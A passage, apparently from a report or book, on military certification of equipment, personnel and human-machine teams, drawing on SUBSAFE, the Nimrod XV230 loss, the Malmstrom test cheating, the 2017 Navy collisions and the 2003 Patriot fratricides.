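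For example, a commander might want 80 percent confidence that the helicopter has at least a 90 percent chance of completing a planned flight. As with the fuses, sixteen successes in a row would be enough. The duty holder might want 95 percent confidence that there will be fewer than one engine failure per 10,000 flying hours. At a constant failure rate, showing this takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which is five years' flying for twenty helicopters that each fly 300 hours a year. Someone who says "We trust the helicopter" could mean either claim, although one needs sixteen flights as evidence and the other needs five years of flying by the whole fleet.

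Tate's objection to the phrase "building in trust" is about AI and autonomous systems, but it applies to any equipment. Designers can make a machine dependable, but they alone cannot determine what evidence will satisfy a regulator or whether operators will rely on the machine in the right situations. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate notes that this might reassure the public but was irrelevant to regulators.

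The proposal has two problems. People who have to state a level of confidence may invent a number when tests cannot supply one, as with very low failure rates, though a mechanic with a fault log can at least contradict an explicit number. A developer who writes a different argument for each audience may also tell each one what it wants to hear. This second problem is easier to manage than the first, provided that all the arguments use the same evidence and an independent reviewer can see all of them.

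### SUBSAFE and the loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction, as presented to Congress. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the submarine. They found 14 percent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes that at least one burst and flooded the engine room. Spray then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

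According to Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and maintains the fleet, the Navy had no true doctrinal guide to submarine safety at the time. Within two months it had created one, the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE).

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy defines which structures and systems matter for SUBSAFE and applies strict rules to their design, materials, fabrication and testing. Only engineers with formal authority over a technical area may approve an exception, and they must identify the risk first.

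Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and pressure-test results, signed by the person who did the work. As Sullivan put it, "Without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification". Even a perfect weld therefore cannot be certified without a record. Whenever someone later opens a system inside the boundary, the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must sign for it. The Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.

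SUBSAFE has two main kinds of audit. Certification audits examine one submarine, including its records and a sample of the installed equipment, after construction or a major overhaul. Functional audits examine the organisations that do the work, including private shipyards and Navy headquarters, and the auditors watch some of the work in progress. When the programme manager presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes the same separation of powers a decade later.

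An official needs some nerve to stop a certification today, because doing so adds to maintenance delays that the whole Navy wants to reduce. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) reports that supporting submarines and crews that the delays kept out of operation cost an estimated $3.4 billion. The wish to avoid delay was also one reason the testing of Thresher's joints was limited.

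Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and one afterwards. That one was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that the programme would not have addressed. No certified submarine had ever sunk. The dates in Lloyd (2006), in *SUBSAFE*, a NASA safety briefing, make the improvement look less dramatic:

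| Years | US submarines lost outside combat |
|---|---|
| 1915–1927 | 7 |
| 1928–1938 | 0 |
| 1939–1945 | 6 |
| 1946–1963 | 3 |
| 1964–2006 | 1 |

Most of the early losses involved older designs or the strain of the Second World War, so the fairest comparison is with the years from 1946. If the yearly risk had stayed the same after 1963, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that at most one of the four losses since 1946 came after 1963. Leaving out Thresher, because its loss led to the programme, raises that chance to about 21 percent. Neither figure allows for changes in the number of submarines or their time at sea. The other two losses between 1946 and 1963 also had different causes: Cochino sank after a battery fire and Stickleback after a collision.

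After 1963 the Navy also restricted how deep its submarines could dive until it understood the accident, and it revised their design and operating procedures. The organisation responsible for naval reactors had its own safety culture, which *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, from the same hearing, traces back 55 years. The loss figures are consistent with SUBSAFE having worked, but they are not enough to separate its effect from the effects of these other factors.

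Better evidence comes from the faults the Navy's own checks uncovered. In 1969 the Navy considered keeping the submarine Queenfish in service for an extra year before its overhaul. Lloyd reports that the inspections went surprisingly badly and showed that SUBSAFE's controls were too weak, so the Navy added regular inspections of critical equipment. In the mid-1980s audits and component failures prompted a senior review, which found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had already set up an independent safety office to strengthen the checks. Sullivan was responsible for the programme's technical requirements and had reason to present it well, which makes his account of its failings more credible.

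### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The design flaws dated from the original fitting of the pipe in about 1969 and from modifications in about 1979 and 1989.

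The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that probably ignited it were both working as designed, and the Military Aviation Authority says that mechanics had maintained the aircraft correctly. XV230 could therefore have passed a check against its design that morning. An assurance case should be able to catch this kind of danger, because the people who write it have to ask whether the design itself is safe.

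BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the aircraft's assurance case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

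Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the checks failed one after another. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later classed H73 as tolerable. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, and the review said this should have been a wake-up call.

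Several statements in the safety case were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority lists some that bear on the fire:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the hot ducts | There were gaps, some parts had no insulation, and some of the rest was in poor condition |
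| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | There were about 30 such leaks in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a way of documenting what they thought they knew. Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but leaks had been common during that time, and the aircraft had carried the refuelling modification for only part of it.

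The review held that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Even allowing for hindsight, this is convincing, because the hazard was already listed and anyone could have noticed that fire protection was missing. The review criticised ten people by role, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation, who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation that distracted staff from safety. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

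### When auditing becomes ritual

The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls more closely than the work itself, and organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. The audit then reassures people whether or not the work is good. If Power's argument applies to military certification, the results of the checks do not reflect performance, and relying on them is unreasonable.

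Much of what Haddon-Cave found supports Power. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complains of "paper safety" and of audits that examined how safety cases were made but neglected their substance. He cites similar evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

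But the Nimrod failure was in one way more basic than the one Power describes, because the independent adviser did not even carry out the ritual. A diligent auditor who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted the open hazards and refused to sign.

SUBSAFE is harder to reconcile with a strong version of Power's claim. It depends on signatures and records, and its functional audits examine procedures, which is the kind of checking he distrusts. It even has a ritual in the ordinary sense, an annual training session in which staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. Yet its auditors also inspect equipment and watch people work, and they have found serious faults in the programme itself. Power's account is more useful as a warning about how audits can decay than as a claim that all of them do.

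Assurance documents become a real check on safety when someone compares them with the equipment and consults the people who use it. A visual inspection of the Nimrod's bay could have shown that it had no fire suppression system, and a mechanic at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, could have told the people writing the safety case how often the couplings leaked. Very few people there knew that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

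The reviewer must also be able to criticise the argument and stop the certificate. On a submarine, the technical authority and the safety office can both do so. QinetiQ's representatives were independent of the manufacturer, but their independence was of little use when they had not read the manufacturer's reports. The finding that would make a reviewer refuse to sign should be clear before the review starts. A reviewer who has never refused anything should be able to explain why.

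Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He also recommended making them short, giving crews and mechanics a major role in them, and having the regulator own them. The ministry kept the old name and gave ownership of cases for aircraft in service to the duty holders. That choice of owner seems wiser, since a regulator that owned a safety case would have to judge its own work.

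Since the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority has found that safety cases are still too often collections of evidence with no argument linking it to a claim. The authority left a template out of its manual because people could fill one in with very little thought.

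## Certification of people

Armed forces certify people for a limited period and keep checking them in the meantime, because people change all the time as they learn, forget, fall ill and go months without practising. A certified aircraft, by contrast, stays much the same until it wears out or someone modifies it.

### How aircrew qualify

Air forces begin by using aptitude tests and interviews to turn away applicants who would probably fail the training, which costs much less than letting them fail once they are flying jets. Doctors check candidates' eyesight, hearing, heart and mental health against stricter standards than those for most military jobs, because a pilot who faints can lose control of the aircraft. They repeat the examination at intervals and can ground a pilot for something as minor as a blocked sinus.

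Students then follow a syllabus, a set series of exercises with a standard for each. They practise emergencies in a simulator, fly with an instructor, and later fly alone under supervision. Finally, an examiner watches a test flight and decides whether to grant a qualification. Each qualification covers a particular aircraft and role, so a pilot qualified to fly a transport by day needs another to refuel it in the air at night.

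A pilot's qualification for a task lasts only while the pilot stays current, meaning that he or she has done the task recently enough. Suppose a squadron requires a night landing every 60 days. A pilot whose last one was 61 days ago is probably no less skilled than the day before, but must now fly with an instructor before carrying passengers at night. A clerk can check currency from a logbook, but it is only a minimum, because a pilot who makes one night landing every 60 days may still land poorly at night.

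Air forces therefore also re-examine their crews. At the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, described a 17-month evaluation cycle. Each evaluation typically includes an open-book test, a closed-book test, an emergency in a simulator and a mission. Crews also take a monthly test on "bold face" procedures, the emergency steps they must remember under stress, and a quarterly test drawn from questions they have in advance. Crews need to memorize emergency steps because they can't look them up during an engine fire. They can safely practice such an emergency only in a simulator, but they also need real flights, which include conditions the simulator doesn't reproduce.

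### The Personnel Reliability Program

The United States requires a separate certification of reliability for work with nuclear weapons. A pilot can pass every flying test and still be unfit to handle them, because of a drinking problem, for example. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) applies the requirement to bomber and missile crews, maintainers and crane operators, but not to cooks and clerks without access to the weapons. The commander alone is accountable for deciding who is fit for duty.

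A certifying official reviews the security investigation, personnel file and medical screening of each candidate for nuclear weapons duty, then interviews the candidate in person. Candidates must be technically competent, emotionally stable and honest, with sound judgement and a positive attitude towards that duty. Drug testing is compulsory. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

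After certifying people, officials must observe them often, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If someone starts a new medicine or is under short-term stress, a doctor advises the certifying official, who decides whether to remove that person from nuclear duties temporarily.

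A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year without starting to revoke the certification. This mild option gives people less reason to hide a problem. To revoke a certification, the official must give written reasons and a second official must review the case. The result stays on permanent record. Someone who loses certification over alcohol can regain it after intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

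The department sometimes needs people before their background investigations are complete. They can receive interim certification, but supervisors may not pair two of them in a two-person team, so every team has at least one person whose investigation is complete.

The programme's main weakness is that it depends heavily on people reporting themselves and their friends. Observation, records and drug tests help, but supervisors see only part of a person's life.

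### Crews and whole units

Capable individuals may still work badly together, so armed forces also certify units. The US Navy certifies its warships in areas such as air warfare, undersea warfare and seamanship. gCaptain, a shipping news site, says the certification measures whether a ship and its crew are well trained and ready for operations. Certification has to expire, partly because the sailors who earned it move to other posts.

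An exercise can expose problems that individual tests miss, such as poor coordination among guards who can each pass a shooting test. In the summer of 2013, a security team at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had to recapture a nuclear missile silo from mock attackers and could not do it quickly enough. According to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014), an internal review called this a "critical deficiency", and the Air Force expanded the training.

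### Why a short examination can support a wide expectation

A flying test lasts a few hours and may include only one engine failure. Handling that failure once is very weak evidence that the pilot would do so reliably, according to the formula for testing fuses. Yet a pilot who passes may carry passengers for more than a year before the next evaluation.

This is reasonable because the examiner knows a great deal about any candidate before the test begins. People share many abilities that need no testing. No examiner checks whether a pilot can recognise a fire engine on the runway from an unusual angle, or understands that an order to land no longer makes sense if the airfield is under water. Abilities also tend to occur together, so a candidate who handles one engine failure calmly, and can explain each step, will probably cope with a slightly different one. Air forces have also watched many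 earlier pilots fly after passing similar tests, which gives them some idea of how well a pass predicts later performance.

Pilots are usually aboard the aircraft they fly, so they have their own reasons to avoid disaster. They can also tell when they are confused, and can say so, ask a colleague or turn back. The examination therefore does not need to cover every situation they could not handle, as long as they usually notice when they are in one. An examiner can assume all this about a person, but not about a machine that passed the same test.

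*Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Salazar, 2020) provides some evidence that a written test can indicate practical skill as well as knowledge. The study tested a random sample of 66 US Navy officers at the end of their first tour at sea. Each officer took written exams on seamanship and the "rules of the road", which ships follow to avoid collisions, and then drove a ship in a simulator while a former captain graded them. Officers who scored higher on the exams also drove better in the simulator.

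Experience, however, did not predict performance, although it ranged from 18 hours at the 5th percentile to 855 at the 95th. This doesn't show that time at sea is useless. The sample was small, and most of the officers had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days, so they may have forgotten much of what they had learned. A US admiral told a graduating class of ship drivers that "mariner skills are perishable", according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

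The argument for short examinations has weak points. Exhausted people lose some of the abilities that examiners take for granted. People may also have more to gain from a good score or a punctual departure than from safety. If their captain punishes doubt, junior officers may not admit that they are unsure.

### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both ships were based in Japan.

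*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017) presented GAO's findings to the Senate. Among crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, the share of warfare certifications that had expired rose from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent by June 2017, and over two-thirds of the expired ones had been out of date for five months or more. CNN (2017), drawing on the same auditors' work, reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certifications. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) adds that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and the McCain six of ten, and that the Navy objected to the findings.

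The planned schedules explain how so many could lapse:

| Share of planned time | Ships based in the US | Ships based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Staying ready outside deployments | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, a practice Navy personnel called "train on the margins". Tiredness may have made the training harder. Pendleton also reported that the Navy had cut crew sizes in the early 2000s without supporting analysis, and that some sailors worked over 100 hours a week.

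Anyone who read the list could see from the expiry dates that the Navy no longer had recent evidence about these crews, but the ships sailed anyway. GAO had warned about the missing training time in May 2015. The Pentagon agreed and said that year that it had drawn up new schedules, but in August 2017 the schedules for these ships were still under review. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, an unresolved objection stops the certification, and an expiry date needs a similar consequence if it is to be more than a reminder.

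None of this proves that the lapses caused the collisions, since a crew with an expired certificate may still navigate well. Three of the Navy's four serious accidents at sea that year involved ships from Yokosuka, the home port of only 13 of its 277 ships, but ships based in Japan also spent far more of their time deployed.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) describes tests of individual officers across the fleet, which gave more direct evidence about skill. An "officer of the deck" leads the team that drives the ship. The requirements to qualify included standing at least 11 watches under instruction and taking part in nine special operations, such as refuelling at sea. Their own captain then decided whether officers were ready, without a common standard of proficiency. Officers in one group told the auditors they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea.

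In early 2018, inspectors from outside the chain of command assessed 164 recently qualified Navy officers. They found significant problems in 29 (18 percent) and had some concerns about another 108 (66 percent). Officials at the Navy's ship-driving school thought the 29 should probably not have qualified. Some current qualifications were therefore unreliable, in addition to the problem of expired ones. The Navy had let captains set the standard, and a captain who needs someone for the night watch has a reason to be lenient.

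### More training and more checks

The Navy planned to triple the ship-driving training that new officers receive, from 174 hours before the collisions to 535 by 2021, and to spend about $467 million on courses and simulators through fiscal year 2025. It also introduced ten skill checks over an officer's career, some of which can affect promotion. In 2018 the school began to limit officers to three attempts at one ship-handling test, which they could previously retake until they passed. Of the 256 mid-career officers it assessed that year, five lost the chance of further promotion at sea.

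All ten checks were in place by March 2022, according to GAO's later updates, and the Navy now assesses more than 1,500 officers a year. Captains have standard criteria for qualifying their officers. Analysts have compared the logbooks of over 1,400 officers with their assessment results, and the Navy has used the analysis to set how many hours of watchkeeping an officer needs.

There is less evidence that officers drive ships better. Eighteen officers took a pilot version of a new course in 2018, and in some cases students with no time at sea outperformed qualified officers who had more than a year of it. But in 2019 the Navy assessed 38 officers and found no improvement on 2018, and the 66 officers Cunha and Salazar studied had almost the same spread of scores as the earlier group. The 38 had started before the courses changed, so their results are little evidence of how well the new training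 works. Senior officials told the auditors that it could take 16 years or more to know whether the changes had produced better captains.

In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. Nobody was hurt, although 120 sailors were asleep about 100 feet from the impact. Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds* reports that investigators likened the accident to the Fitzgerald collision. The captain had gone to his cabin and told the officer of the deck to notify him if another vessel came within 1,000 yards. The officer passed other ships without consulting the captain or the sailors who normally supply navigation information. By the time the captain reached the bridge, the merchant ship was 500 yards away.

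The collision shows how much depends on officers asking for help early, which a written test can hardly measure, though one collision cannot show that the reforms failed. The investigators also recommended using short-answer questions instead of multiple choice to test the rules for avoiding collisions. That would be a better test, because an officer on a dark bridge has to remember the rule without seeing four options.

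An article from the Center for Maritime Strategy argues that the Navy's reforms reward officers for avoiding risk when they should learn to manage it, and that safe navigation is only the minimum for a crew that may have to fight. The criticism of what the new checks leave out is fair, but the 2018 results suggest that many officers had not yet reached that minimum.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In 2013, officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that some of them had been cheating. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) recounts that investigators looking into drug use had found test material on officers' phones. The official report said the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO, a Montana radio station.

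By March 2014 the Air Force had substantiated cheating allegations against 79 officers in a wing with roughly 200 missile officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known and said nothing. Phone records suggested that the cheating might go back to November 2011.

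Wilson said that none of these officers had needed to cheat to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders sometimes used test scores alone to decide promotions. Expecting perfect scores was unreasonable. An officer with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 30-question test about 94 percent of the time, but would get every question right only about 21 percent of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in one month would be about 1 percent. Even an officer with a 99 percent chance on each question would manage it in only about two months out of five.

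An officer who can answer 30 questions from memory can probably answer many others, so a good score is normally evidence of wider knowledge. Answers copied from a phone don't provide that evidence, so commanders at Malmstrom could no longer use the tests to tell who knew the job, even though testing continued on schedule and the results were excellent. Wilson may be right that the officers would have passed without cheating, but showing that requires evidence other than the scores.

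Missile officers had little personal incentive to remember emergency procedures. Unlike a pilot, who may die that afternoon after forgetting one, a missile officer will probably never need it, whereas a score of 93 could hurt the officer's career immediately. Commanders made this worse by demanding high scores "while tacitly condoning" some rule-bending, according to the investigation's findings, quoted in the Observer-Reporter, a Pennsylvania newspaper.

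The Personnel Reliability Program did not catch the cheating either, even though its members have a duty to report one another. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have gone very differently if one person had spoken up. The Air Force then asked every missile officer, as part of that same duty, whether they knew of any cheating. No one outside Malmstrom said yes, and Wilson cited this as evidence that the cheating had not spread. Their answers are weak evidence, because dozens of officers at Malmstrom had just kept quiet about cheating. Investigators also held focus groups at the other bases.

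The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the wing resigned. It also began recording the monthly tests only as pass or fail. Wilson planned to evaluate missile crews much like aircrew, with bold-face procedures, a simulator session and an examiner watching them on duty every 17 months.

These changes give officers who can already pass less reason to cheat, and officers can't text each other answers for an observed shift. But a struggling officer still has a reason to cheat on the written tests. Crews also can't practise by launching real missiles, so the Air Force has to rely on the simulator for the task that matters most.

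## Testing people and machines as one system

A certified machine and a qualified operator can still perform poorly together, because the result also depends on how often the operator corrects the machine's mistakes and overrules it when it is right.

### Joint accuracy

Suppose a machine labels each aircraft it detects as friendly or hostile, and an operator can change the label. Let p be how often the machine is right, s how often the operator spoils a right label, and c how often the operator catches a wrong one. The final label is right if the machine was right and the operator left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and the operator corrected it. The accuracy of the pair is therefore:

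p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Here are two invented cases:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right (p) | 95% | 90% |
| Operator spoils a right label (s) | 2% | 1% |
| Operator catches a wrong label (c) | 20% | 70% |
| Joint accuracy | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Wrong labels left per 1,000 | 59 | 39 |

Machine B performs worse than machine A on its own but better with an operator. Perhaps machine B displays the height, speed and radio signals behind each label, so its operator can see when something is wrong, while machine A displays only the label. Machine A would do better without an operator, because in 1,000 decisions its operator catches 10 of its 50 mistakes but adds 19 new ones.

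An operator improves on the machine only by correcting more mistakes than they add. If the machine labels a fraction p of cases correctly, and the operator corrects a fraction c of its wrong labels but changes a fraction s of its right labels to wrong ones, then (1 − p)c must be greater than ps. This gets harder as machines improve. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time and its operator changes 2 percent of right labels to wrong ones, the operator adds about 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and can correct at most 10.

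People also check consistently accurate automation less carefully, so raising p may lower c. If a software upgrade turned machine B into machine A, every test of the machine alone would show an improvement, but the team would make about 50 percent more mistakes.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a commander can't, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile missile through have very different consequences. Testers therefore need separate figures for friendly and hostile targets.

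Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, make the same comparison between a 95 percent machine and a 90 percent one, without figures for the people. They call measuring this trade-off an open problem. They think the "system" under test should include everyone whose actions affect its performance. Many military designs depend on a person correcting the machine's errors, but the paper says testers generally don't check effectively whether people do this, and often ignore the chance that someone will overrule a correct machine. Testers may therefore have a good figure for p and none for s or c. Five specialists made these judgements at a conference session without surveying test programmes, but the history of the Patriot supports them.

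### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A clock error had contributed to the Patriot's failure at Dhahran twelve years earlier, but this time the problem was largely how crews and software worked together.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, whereas the Patriot operates lower, in more cluttered skies where misidentification is more likely.

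At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this policy after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement and the Army believed automatic mode had worked well. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on it too much. The Army kept using it, and also reduced its crews' experience and training. After the 2003 accidents, a member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

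The first accident came early on 23 March, local time, when a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, as it began its descent, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic query to find out whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

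Several separate checks had gone well. Ground crew had successfully tested the Tornado's encrypted identification equipment before the engines started. It later developed a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without the equipment, but they could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot crew were fully trained and followed their rules of engagement. American investigators also concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report.

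There were other gaps between the parts of the system. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the sky. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. In the formula's terms, their training had kept c low.

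Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was killed. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted someone to check before any launch. Hawley recounts that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The Patriot missile searched for a target where the false track had been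 and found a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala, south of Baghdad.

The second look was a sensible idea, but it created a new way for communication between people and the machine to fail. An exercise with ordinary crews might have exposed the problem, because one of them would probably have given the same order.

Investigators and Hawley disagree about how much to blame the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, although the public summary gave no details. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do. Both accounts could be partly right, since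 soldiers can break a written rule while following habits their training and commanders encouraged.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, with eight successes and one probable success. The crews' trust in the automation was therefore justified against ballistic missiles, but it was badly misplaced when friendly aircraft were nearby.

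The board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriots, radar aircraft and warships shared much less information than people tended to assume. It criticised the Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation. These suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the war coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged.

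Even rare mistakes matter at that ratio. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine detected all nine missiles but also mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. The same machine would be 99.95 percent accurate in a test with equal numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, and few of its operators would see a false alarm during that test.

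The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the machine but doubts that people can supervise it reliably. An Army general had told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. Requiring the crew to press an approval button does little if they have no basis for refusing.

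The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003, and it taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews moved on before they became experts. Operational tests of new software still revealed similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

Faults found in testing still have to be acted on. Ding notes that testers had discovered before the war that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. He blames the way military software projects are usually run, with operators trying the system only when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive.

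### Controls that produce mistakes

Both s and c depend on the display as well as the operator's skill, since the same operator may do well with one display and badly with another. The 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain is an example. Most of the ship's warfare certifications had expired, as the previous section described, but Ding shows that the controls were also confusing.

About an hour before the collision, the McCain's captain switched the navigation system to a backup mode, which let sailors at different stations take over the steering. This mode removed built-in safeguards, but he often used it, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. The sailors became confused about which station controlled which propeller. US accident investigators concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

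Operators told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own human factors engineers, who study how people use equipment. It surveyed crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

A similar problem may help explain why the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to one reconstruction that Ding describes, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they got the American aircraft's data, which could be why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. If this account is right, the crew's apparent distrust of the system was partly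 a response to misleading information it had given them.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

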